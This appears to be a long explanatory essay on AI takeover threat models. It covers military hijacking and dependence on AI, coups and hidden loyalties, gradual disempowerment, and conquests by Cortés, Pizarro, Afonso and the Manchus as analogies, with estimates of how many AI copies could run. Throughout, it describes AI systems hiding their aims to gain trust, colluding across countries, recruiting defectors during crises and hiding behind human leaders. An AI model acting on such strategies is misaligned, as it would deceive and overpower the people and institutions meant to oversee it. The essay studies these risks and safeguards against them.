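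Steckler's objections to the first route come partly from his experience as a company commander. The United States has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate nearly all of this equipment, keep it behind locks and guards, and don't connect it to the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of it. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of his equipment, including the drones, even if it controlled all of the internet and the power grid.

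This is good evidence against a sudden hijacking of today's forces, but those forces would still be vulnerable to disruption. Attack helicopters need fuel and spare parts, which armies order through computer networks, so a long enough loss of power and communications would ground many aircraft that can't be hacked. That would stop some of the AI's opponents from fighting, but it would not give the AI any helicopters to use itself.

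Hijacking would be possible only if the military replaced much of this equipment with weapons that an AI could operate, and Steckler's examples suggest that it replaces equipment very slowly. Some US cavalry units were still on horseback in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Until 2019, the system for commanding America's nuclear forces still relied on 8-inch floppy disks, a storage format from the 1970s. In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing its A-10 attack aircraft, but it was still flying them in the 2020s.

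Most of these delays happened in peacetime or far from the fighting. Armies that expect to lose without a new weapon can move much faster. Ukraine had few small drones at the start of the 2022 war, and in 2024 it made more than a million. Almost all of those had human pilots, so they are better evidence of how fast an army can adopt a cheap machine than of how fast it would let the machine choose its own targets.

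Slow adoption also has a drawback that is missing from Steckler's argument. A military that keeps its old equipment is hard to hijack but easier to outclass. An OpenAI paper on international security considers what would happen if AI produced a century of military science every decade. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which are useful as a nuclear deterrent only while they are hard to find. At that rate, before the last one entered service, military science would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected when that submarine retired. Slow adoption might keep an AI out of the submarines' controls but leave them exposed to one that had learned to find them.

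That danger arises if AI systems build their own weapons, and the main obstacle there is that manufacturing takes time and is visible. New weapons would also have to work against opponents looking for their weak points, and an AI fighting all of humanity would have many determined opponents. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a military AI better than humans on average would probably still have blind spots, especially when first deployed, and that determined adversaries could find and exploit them.

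Keeping equipment offline protects least against persuasion and threats. Even if hackers can't reach a tank, its crew follows orders from leaders who rely on reports and advice, which an AI could try to influence. Still, officers are likely to question an order to surrender to a machine, much more so than an order to move to another base. Guards and old technology also protect the nuclear arsenal, so it is an unpromising target. An AI might find it easier to threaten people with a weapon it had made itself, such as an engineered disease.

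Steckler's last obstacle is that automating an army would take years, during which he expects the world to become more alert to the risks. The incidents of 2026 support him to some extent, because the agents misbehaved long before they could do serious harm, and people found out. But the extra time helps only if warning signs appear and somebody acts on them, and an AI that hid its aims until it was strong enough would spend those years gaining trust.

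Even so, Steckler thinks poorly controlled AI systems in armed forces already pose large threats well short of a takeover, and that many of the solutions would help against both.

### Could armies come to depend on AI?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that militaries will eventually hand over control because they will have little choice. She compares this to police needing cars once criminals drive them. AI can already find flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to repair them in time. If AI could also commit fraud too fast and too subtly for human auditors, they would need AI to catch it. If intelligent drones could hunt down anyone in the world, people might need AI surveillance and police drones for protection.

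At the end of this process, every country's military would depend completely on AI for protection from other countries' AI. Cotra thinks many of these systems could be misaligned at once, since developers would probably have trained them in similar ways. The American and Chinese systems might then cooperate against both governments, as they do in one ending of *AI 2027*, even if their goals differed. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects people threatened by one AI to have comparably powerful AIs on their side. Cotra expects this too, but worries that people would have nothing else to rely on.

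Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, described similar pressure in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but competition in war pushes them to. He thinks this could lead to a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast and complex for humans to keep up.

Steckler and Cotra agree more than they seem to. Steckler concedes that every obstacle could be overcome, and Cotra describes an eventual outcome without saying when it would happen. Their factual disagreement is over how quickly and completely armed forces will automate. Steckler expects bureaucracy, cost and caution to keep people in charge of most weapons for a long time, while Cotra expects rival AI to make that caution too risky to maintain.

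The 2026 evidence on military use of AI differs between office work and weapons. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, has reached 1.5 million users. Some of them may have tried it only once, but this is still fast for an organisation that has been slow to replace old technology. Planning is changing as well. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how, in 2025, an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base drafted courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses.

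Armies have also used general-purpose models in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, a Palantir system that brings military data together for commanders. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August, after testing that included exercises with about 550 personnel.

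Militaries have adopted AI quickly for advice and planning, but much more slowly in weapons. This supports Steckler's view on hijacking, at least for now, but is less reassuring about persuasion. An AI that summarises the intelligence, drafts the options and ranks them can influence what a general orders without controlling any weapons. Nobody has shown a military AI doing this for its own purposes, but the opportunity no longer depends on inventing new hardware.

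### How much of an army is enough?

An AI would need to control only a decisive share of a military force, not every tank. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) examines what happens when one hack, one insider or one misaligned system can take over that much of a force. Today, officers and soldiers limit the damage from a bad order because the law expects them to refuse it in certain narrow circumstances. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, went beyond that duty in 1983 when his computers reported five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and correctly guessed that the system had malfunctioned. As machines replace the people between the top commander and the weapon, fewer people can make such a judgement.

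Torges recommends three kinds of safeguard that countries with nuclear weapons already use:

- Forces should act only on genuine orders, which commanders can prove with cryptography.
- No single system should be able to reach too much of the force, and different parts of it should not share one weakness.
- An order from the top to use force should need a second person's agreement, or machines further down should refuse clearly illegal orders.

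The cryptography is only as secure as its mathematics, and AI has recently become good at finding weaknesses in that mathematics. Limiting how much one system can reach is probably the most important protection against a misaligned AI. If an army bought its robots from five suppliers, each using its own model for a fifth of the force, one misaligned model would control 20% of the robots and face the other 80%. But if all five suppliers built on the same underlying model, or if the five models colluded, misaligned AI could control all of the robots.

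AI systems built on the same underlying models are a realistic worry. Elbaum (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that Pentagon systems rely on frontier models that the public can also use, and only a few companies make such models.

Torges expects commanders to accept the first two safeguards, because genuine orders and limited damage protect their own control. They have more reason to resist the third, which would constrain them. This is fairly good news, because the first two matter most against a disloyal machine. The third would matter if a commander trusted an AI's advice too much.

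### What coups teach about takeovers

Judging by past coups, seizing a state takes far fewer troops than defeating its army. A small group of junior officers took power in Libya in 1969 while the king was abroad, and met little resistance. Most coups work roughly this way, with a few units seizing the capital while everyone else waits to see who wins.

Coup plotters need at least a few military units to cooperate, and this has protected many governments. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, security service and police tried to take power in Moscow. They failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups that advanced AI would remove this protection. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom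 can refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, and strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly make government and military AI obey him alone. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to a particular person, so that military robots passed every security test and later carried out a coup. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to later models. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI far better than any human at designing weapons, planning and hacking.

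In a post introducing the study, Forethought's researchers point out that the standard story of AI takeover follows nearly the same steps, except that the AI seizes power for itself. Robots that could replace disobedient soldiers would be as useful to a disloyal AI as to a disloyal general. A hidden loyalty is equally dangerous when the AI is loyal to itself, and it may be harder to discover because no human has to install the loyalty, send the AI instructions or keep the plot secret.

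An AI acting for itself would also avoid a problem that a human plotter faces. A general who plans to seize power with robots has to be sure that they will obey him, which means solving the alignment problem at least well enough for his own purposes. The AI would face this problem only if it relied on other AI systems or on copies of itself that might disagree with it.

Soldiers often stay in their barracks during a coup because the new rulers are their countrymen and will probably go on paying them. They would have much less reason to stay there if they knew that an AI was taking control of their country for good. The AI would therefore do better to hide behind a human leader, perhaps one who thought the coup was his own. But it would then face the difficulties of recruiting him, and it would eventually have to remove him or keep him ignorant.

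Coups are also a limited model because they capture a single state whose ministries and tax offices still work, while a takeover has to deal with every state that could reverse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the best way to seize control of the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI and expand from there. An AI could try the same, but other nuclear powers would be watching.

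### A company and its government

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a Forethought post from November 2026, considers the risk of people, rather than AI systems, taking control. It estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. More than half of this comes from routes involving a head of government. The two biggest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%. This figure is low mainly because a government would probably notice a company in its own country gaining too much power, and could step in.

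These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and does what the people controlling it intend, so they don't estimate the chance of AI takeover. They also combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling, and their ranges are wide. The reason the company figure is low is more useful than the figure, because a misaligned AI inside a company would have to get past the same government.

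That obstacle can disappear in two ways. The government might not notice, which is more likely if the AI is also hiding its abilities from the company. Or the government might depend on the suspect AI for its own defence. Cotra especially fears the second possibility. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could end up with far more capable AI than its rivals, and the country might then have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the army would still exist, but they would get their evidence, their plans and perhaps their drones from the system they were supposed to restrain.

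One reader of Cotra's essay thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies first. This would deal with the threat from an ambitious chief executive, but if the AI itself were the threat, nationalisation would bring the AI closer to the armed forces.

Remedies can conflict in the same way. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company can keep a secret advantage. This would give everyone else equally good defences if the model served its makers too faithfully, but if the model had aims of its own, the rule would put copies of it in government ministries. She also suggests training models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking that nobody has secretly trained them to do otherwise. This would help against both dangers, as long as the checks could detect a hidden aim.

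### Losing control without a seizure

People might also give up control through many small decisions, none of which looks like a surrender. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system plotted to gain power.

The argument starts from the claim that governments and companies have served ordinary people largely because they needed them. A state funded by taxes on wages has a strong interest in healthy, educated and reasonably contented workers. If AI did nearly every job better and more cheaply, the state could tax AI profits instead, and that interest would weaken. Managers and officials would face pressure to use fewer people, and those who refused would lose out to competitors who didn't. AI could displace people in the same way in culture and even in companionship.

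Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may be unable to stop this even if they notice it, because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Votes are also a weaker defence if AI shapes what voters read and carries out what governments decide. Rose Hadshar said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. She doubts that they will automatically keep working when vast AI workforces can get round them. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations have always restrained American presidents, even as their powers grew, and that AI would remove those limits.

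This argument depends on incentives, which can change. Voters could decide to share out the profits from AI or reserve some decisions for people, and they would have years to do it. The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt.

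MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which discusses AI and critical infrastructure, suggests judging such scenarios by starting from the world as it is and imagining what happens next, without assuming any "convenient miracles" on humanity's side. By that test, the early steps look likely. For example, the Pentagon has voluntarily put up posters urging its staff to use AI.

A takeover doesn't have to be fast, violent or planned, so whether an outcome counts as one depends on where control ends up. If AI systems run the economy and the state, most people want to change this, and the systems or the institutions they run can prevent it, then a takeover has happened, even though nobody can say exactly when. If a few rich owners still give the orders, power has become concentrated among people instead. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if competition drove events and no person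 or AI could steer them.

Consent is harder to judge, because most people might approve of each step, such as letting AI dispatch ambulances or run the power market, but oppose the combined result. It seems right to call this a takeover if people never agreed to make the arrangement permanent and would now undo it if they could. It would not be a takeover if most people understood that the arrangement would be permanent and still wanted it, even if their choice was unwise.

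Some people favour deliberately handing control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an extremely powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports this, and says the general public strongly opposes it. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that the only stable alternative AI companies can offer is not building superintelligence. If a company handed over control while most people objected, that would be an AI takeover aided by the company's leaders, whatever their intentions.

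Gradual dependence would also remove most of the obstacles to a deliberate takeover. Steckler's helicopters are safe from AI because people fly them, but people could decide to let AI fly them instead. An AI that already ran the supply depots, power stations and repair shops would not need to defeat an army. It could refuse to hand them back, and people might no longer know how to run them.

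## Historical conquests by small forces with local allies

If people didn't hand over control bit by bit, AI systems would have to win it from a weak starting position. Kokotajlo (2020), who later worked on *AI 2027*, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a party might not need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over the world. He cited three conquests from the early 16th century in which small groups of Europeans overcame much larger opponents. He warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases could not prove anything about AI.

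| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1515 |
| European force | About 500 soldiers at first, about 1,000 at the end | 168 soldiers at first | Usually about 1,000 soldiers, with a fleet |
| Opponent | Aztec Empire, about 5 million people | Inca Empire, larger still | Port cities and states around the Indian Ocean |
| Technology | Steel, horses, crossbows, a few cannons | Steel, horses, a few guns | Better ships, armour and cannons, though some opponents had more guns |
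| Local allies | Tlaxcala and other city-states | Inca factions and peoples under Inca rule | Local enemies of the ports' rulers |
| Outcome | The capital fell after two years | The capital fell after one year, the last Inca stronghold after 40 | Portugal held Goa, Malacca and Hormuz |

### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 without permission from the governor of Cuba, his superior. In September he fought the state of Tlaxcala, which then became his ally. He went on to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, where he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. When the governor sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army.

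By then the capital was in revolt. On the night of 30 June 1520, the Spaniards tried to slip away, and Aztec warriors killed half of them and thousands of their allies, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick. The rest took refuge in Tlaxcala. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors, and the city fell in August.

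Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532, at the end of a civil war. He persuaded the winner, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed him and killed his attendants. For months he gave orders through the captive emperor, then had him killed. With help from some Inca generals, he took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a new emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco.

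Afonso had a more limited aim. Portugal wanted to control Indian Ocean trade, so he seized the ports the trade passed through and mostly left the empires behind them alone.

Kokotajlo's numbers mostly agree with those of historians. The University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519* also lists about 500 soldiers for Cortés, but it counts 16 horses rather than Kokotajlo's 13 and adds 200 to 300 Cuban and African slaves who carried and cooked for the soldiers. The standard figure for Pizarro's force is 168.

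Kokotajlo's summaries of events need more correction. He describes Tlaxcala as a city considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and he dates its alliance with the Spaniards to after their flight from the capital. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, explains that Tlaxcala had stayed out of the empire for decades, and dates its first battles with the Spaniards to September 1519. Kokotajlo also dates the completion of Afonso's plan to 1513 at the latest, but Afonso failed that year to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

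### Four disadvantages

Kokotajlo's conclusion is fairly modest. He thinks the three cases show that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, despite four disadvantages:

- It has only a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had.
- Its technology and its diplomatic and strategic skill are better than its opponents', but not by much. Armoured Spaniards could still die in battle, and their gunpowder was limited.
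- It knows very little about its opponents at the start. When Cortés sailed, Europeans had known about the Americas for less than 30 years.
- It is disunited. Cortés had to fight a Spanish army in the middle of his campaign, and Pizarro ended up in a civil war with other conquistadors.

So a takeover by a small AI, in "mildly favorable circumstances", is in his view less implausible than people sometimes think.

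Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the results. Suppose Cortés had given 500 local warriors all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered it. He thinks the Europeans also had more relevant experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century attacking ports and building forts around Africa. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits.

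The thought experiment of five hundred Mexican warriors with Spanish swords leaves out the ships that let the Spanish send to Cuba for more weapons and men. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend argues that technology was decisive, including ships, navigation tools and printing presses as well as weapons. On her account, the Spanish lead was large enough to ensure victory. If so, the conquest of Mexico is a poor example of winning with a moderate lead. She also finds little evidence that anyone in Mexico seriously took the Spaniards for gods, and Kokotajlo agrees. The Aztecs recognised the technology gap and tried to respond to it.

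Some Spanish equipment gave less of an advantage than its reputation suggests. Many Spaniards replaced their own armour with local cotton armour, which protected well against blows and slashes, though according to HistoryNet it did not stop Spanish projectiles at close range. The apparent size of the Spanish lead therefore depends on whether one compares individual soldiers or whole societies.

In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, given a few months after his original post, Kokotajlo described how he thinks such conquests work. The conqueror wins a small fight, which brings him allies, and uses them to win a bigger one, so he doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. People then start to obey him because they expect others to. The growth of Cortés's army fits this well. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* estimates that Tlaxcala first added 10,000 to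 20,000 warriors to his 500 or so Spaniards, which would have made the Spaniards 2 to 5% of the combined force. By the final siege they were about 1%.

### Whose war was it?

Those percentages raise the question of who conquered whom. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books on the Spanish conquests and finds that historians have largely stopped asking how a few Spaniards beat huge empires. They think the question is misleading because Indigenous people did so much of the fighting and had their own reasons for it. One of the historians, Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Another, Matthew Restall, now regrets using the phrase "native allies", because local leaders were often the ones who made the alliances. In the north of the Inca Empire, too, thousands of Cañari warriors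 marched with one Spanish commander.

This weakens Kokotajlo's first lesson. The Spaniards began with a tiny share of the region's resources, but the alliance that took Tenochtitlan had a large share. This is still consistent with his account of conquest as alliance-building, and arguably supports it. But we then need to explain how the smallest partner in the alliance ended up in charge of the others.

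Local allies helped the Spanish partly because they misjudged what they were joining. In central Mexico, the winner of a war usually taxed the loser and left its government, religion and trade alone. Carballo argues that the Tlaxcaltecs expected something similar, while Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Their expectation was reasonable, since every empire they knew had behaved this way, and they had no way to find out how the Spanish had treated the people of the Caribbean over the previous 25 years.

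The change of rulers also took much longer than the siege. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog points out that Mexico was very far from under Spanish control in 1521. Campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years, and Indigenous fighters continued to outnumber Spaniards on the Spanish side. The conquests look quick only if they are considered complete when a capital is captured, rather than when rule is secure.

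Writers on AI disagree about how well the Spanish treated their local allies. Kokotajlo says the Spanish betrayed them and broke their treaties. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay posted by early 2024, says the allies received substantial long-term benefits, and infers that an AI might keep its promises to people to protect its reputation.

Tlaxcala's experience was somewhere in between. It kept some self-government for the rest of the century as a recognised "Indian Republic", but had to keep arguing for it. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes an illustrated book that Tlaxcala sent to the Crown, asking to be excused from tribute because of its military aid. Another Tlaxcalan history, presented to the king, shows the Tlaxcaltecs welcoming Cortés with turkeys and leaves out their earlier battles against him. Other allies did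 worse. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala helped the Spanish fight neighbouring peoples, then rebelled against the Spanish twice.

### Disease, reinforcements and failed expeditions

Several of Kokotajlo's readers thought he had underrated disease, to which people in the Americas had no immunity. In Mexico the timing partly supports him. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the troops who came to arrest Cortés, after he had won over Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma. But it killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who took over during the revolt, before the siege began. It also struck Cortés's allies, so it didn't weaken only his enemies. The timing in Peru supports Kokotajlo less, because an epidemic had reached the Incas before Pizarro did.

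Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped both men, mainly by causing chaos that they could exploit. Afonso matters to his argument because no epidemic helped him in the Indian Ocean, where people had traded with the Mediterranean world for centuries and shared many of its diseases. His example shows that Europeans could win surprising victories without help from disease. But because he captured ports rather than empires and had the support of a royal fleet, it doesn't show that a few hundred Europeans could have taken over an empire of millions without disease.

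The conquerors also received reinforcements, which complicates Kokotajlo's claim that they finished more or less without support from home. Spain and Portugal did commit only a small part of their strength, but Cortés doubled his army with men sent to arrest him, and other ships brought him soldiers, horses and powder. Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, joined him with about 150 men within months of Atahualpa's capture. Kokotajlo himself suggests that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences by claiming to speak for a distant king. A steady flow of settlers later helped turn conquest into rule, while disease reduced the populations they governed.

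*Competing Conquerors* points out that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if a few events had gone differently, but more Europeans would have come. Similarly, people who stopped one misaligned AI would still have to deal with the next, unless they also changed how developers built AI systems.

The cases might also be a biased sample, since successful conquerors are better remembered than failed ones. Kokotajlo replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he didn't pick two successes from a long list of failures. He had also predicted from those two cases that he would find a similar conquest elsewhere at about the same time, which led him to Afonso. Making the prediction first is better than picking a third case because it fits, though he was still searching for a success. When asked about failures, he guessed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties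 had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

Other attempts at conquest failed in different ways. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led an expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534. Many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come froze to death in the Andes, and Almagro had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but lost it within three decades. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off the Spanish for centuries. Afonso failed at Calicut in 1510 as well as at Aden, and Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522.

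One success shows that such a conquest is possible, so none of these failures refutes Kokotajlo's conclusion, and they matter more for estimating how often such attempts work. They also suggest that centralised opponents were easier to conquer. Mexico and Peru each had an emperor to seize and a tribute system to take over, while the Mapuche had neither. One reader of Kokotajlo's post noted that peoples in Africa and Brazil without a central government sometimes played the Europeans off against each other. A modern state has a government that someone could capture, but the world as a whole doesn't.

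### The Manchus and their Chinese helpers

Cortés's Tlaxcaltec allies owed the Aztecs no loyalty, so they were not defectors. The Manchu conquest of China in the 17th century is a closer test of what people who knowingly defect can do. Writers on AI often mention Cortés, but none seems to have studied the Manchus in comparable depth.

The Manchus lived north-east of the Great Wall. They numbered perhaps a million at most, while Ming China had well over 100 million people. They went to war with the Ming in 1618. They had excellent cavalry and a disciplined state, but the Ming had better artillery. In 1626, European-style cannons helped the Ming repel a Manchu attack on the fortified town of Ningyuan.

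Defectors helped to close that gap. In the winter of 1631, badly supplied Ming soldiers mutinied under two officers, Kong Youde and Geng Zhongming. They captured the port of Dengzhou, where Portuguese instructors had been training Ming gunners. A Ming army besieged them there, and in 1633 they escaped by sea and joined the Manchus, bringing European-style cannons and trained crews. The Manchus had already begun to cast such guns with the help of Chinese craftsmen, but without the defectors they would have needed much longer to produce trained crews.

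Other Chinese advised the Manchus. Fan Wencheng, a scholar from the north-east, had served them since 1618 and helped them build a Chinese-style government. Hong Chengchou was one of the Ming's leading commanders until the Manchus captured him in 1642 and he changed sides. Both men knew what Chinese officials and townspeople would accept from a foreign army, and in 1644 they urged the Manchu regent, Dorgon, to keep his troops from looting and to present his invasion as a campaign against rebels.

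The rebels had taken Beijing that April, and the last Ming emperor to rule there had hanged himself. General Wu Sangui held the Shanhai Pass, where the Great Wall meets the sea, with an army that RealClearBooks' *A Field Guide to Determining a Traitor* (2026) puts at 60,000. He asked the Manchus for help against the rebels. Dorgon made Wu submit first, and Wu then opened the pass. Together they defeated the rebel army in late May, and within about ten days the Manchus were in Beijing.

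Manchu armies had broken through the Wall further west several times since 1629, so RealClearBooks overstates Wu's importance as a gatekeeper when it calls the pass the only traversable route to the capital. Those armies had plundered the country and gone home, because they couldn't hold what they took with a Ming army still at the pass behind them. When Wu changed sides, that threat ended and his troops joined the Manchu army.

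These men changed sides mainly because their other options were bad, and clever persuasion had little to do with it. Kong and Geng were fleeing a Ming army, Hong was a prisoner, and Wu was caught between the rebels and the Manchus after his own government had collapsed. An AI's best chance of recruiting senior people might likewise come during a war or a coup, when their alternatives are similarly bad.

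The Manchus kept their promises to the generals for a long time. They made Wu a prince, and he came to govern the south-west of China almost as his own kingdom. When the court tried to take this power away in 1673, he rebelled, and the Manchus needed eight years to defeat him and his allies. Wu's army had made it hard for the Manchus to break their promises to him. An adviser who could offer an AI only expertise would be in a weaker position, because the AI would no longer need him once it had learned what he knew.

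Some of the doubts about the Americas do not apply to this case. The Manchus conquered a huge empire without an overall lead in technology, and smallpox was a greater danger to them than to the Chinese, many of whom had survived it in childhood. But the Manchus had a state, a large army and decades to prepare, and Chinese rebels destroyed the government in Beijing before the Manchus arrived. Even then, they took until 1662 to eliminate the last Ming claimant on the mainland, and Chinese soldiers did much of the fighting.

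### What carries over to AI

All four conquests suggest that a conqueror need not begin stronger than everyone else combined. An AI could start weak, win some people over, and use their strength to win over or defeat others. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The first group wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. In each conquest the newcomers also exploited a conflict that was already under way, so a divided world would be easier to take over than a united one.

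AI systems may also compete with each other as conquerors did. Cortés didn't wait until Spain was stronger in the region, because another Spaniard might then have reached the Aztecs first. *Competing Conquerors* argues that a group of AI systems that feared a rival group could strike early for the same reason, before it was sure of winning. It would then need human collaborators more than a group that waited, and people would have a better chance of defeating it.

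An AI would have some advantages that the conquistadors lacked. Cortés depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman, to interpret for him. Current AI models already speak most major languages and have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so an AI would probably know a great deal about people from the start. This makes Kokotajlo's lesson about ignorance less important for AI. An AI could also make copies of itself, while Cortés had to wait for another ship to replace dead soldiers.

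But the conquerors and the people they conquered were all human, so these cases are a poor guide to what a much wider gap in intelligence would mean. Sharing a species also made alliances easier. Spaniards and Indigenous nobles could seal an agreement with a marriage, though the women often had no choice, and the Manchu rulers could take over an office that their new subjects already respected. Few people would see an AI as just another contender for power, so they might unite against it unless it hid behind a human leader.

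The conquistadors could also live off the land, eating local maize, and could fight with swords when their powder ran out. One reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that conquest has become less attractive partly because modern armies need fuel and precisely made ammunition, which they can't get from farms. AI systems depend on industry even more than armies do, since people still supply the power and spare parts for their data centres.

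Finally, the Aztecs and Incas did not know what was coming. Atahualpa had probably never heard of Moctezuma, so he couldn't learn from Moctezuma's capture. The Incas adapted quickly once they understood their opponents, and Dyck notes that they captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, but by then the Spaniards held Cuzco and had many allies. People today can learn from the history of these conquests, early incidents with misbehaving AI agents, and the public argument about the danger. The Ming also had warning, after 26 years of war with the Manchus, but they couldn't pay their soldiers reliably or spare enough of them from fighting the rebels.

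## How large the capability gap would have to be

The Manchus conquered a far more populous empire without an overall lead in technology, so better weapons are only one way to be ahead. AI systems could also be ahead in quality of thought, speed or numbers, and a lead in one of these doesn't guarantee a lead in the others.

Quality is how good a party's best ideas are, however long they take. A beginner who studies a chess position for a year may still miss the move that a grandmaster sees in a minute. Speed determines how much thinking fits into a day. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would do a month's work every day. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay about differences in intelligence, suggests imagining that you wake up for only one day a month while everyone else carries on. Numbers can partly replace speed, because a computer that runs one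 copy fast can usually run several copies more slowly. Neither reliably replaces quality, since a thousand beginners together don't play as well as a grandmaster. Technology takes time to build, and its owner can lose it to a thief or an enemy.

It also matters whether the AI is ahead of other AIs, people, or both. An equally capable rival system protects people only if it won't join the attacker. A system might be well ahead of every other AI but only slightly better than a skilled person, in which case people might be able to resist it without much help from AI.

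### Human-level AI in enormous numbers

Karnofsky's scenario depends on the number of AI systems and doesn't require each one to be more capable than a human. He explains how he arrived at several hundred million systems in the footnotes of his Cold Takes essay.

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, much as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than running it costs any one user. Once training ends, the company can use the same computers to run copies. If training took *T* arithmetic operations and one copy needs *r* operations a second, the number of copies it can run for a year is

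*N* = *T* / (*r* × 31.5 million),

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 a second for each copy, which gives about 320 million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had.

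Both inputs come from a report by Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would need, and both could be wrong by large factors. Karnofsky assumed that running the AI would take a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the number of copies falls to 32 million. He also assumed a fairly low amount of computing for training, so that human-level AI could arrive by about 2036. A higher amount would mean more copies but a later date.

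A training run of 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. If the price of computation halved every two and a half to four years, the same run would cost between about $150 billion and $750 billion in 2036. That is enormous for one training run, but perhaps not impossible for a large government or the richest companies.

Leading AI companies seldom publish these figures now, so repeating the calculation for a current model requires guesses. Suppose training took 10^27 operations, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each fragment of a word it writes, at about two operations per weight, and writes 50 fragments a second. One copy then needs 10^13 operations a second, and the computing used for training could run about 3.2 million copies for a year. If each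 copy needed as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, the number would be 320,000.

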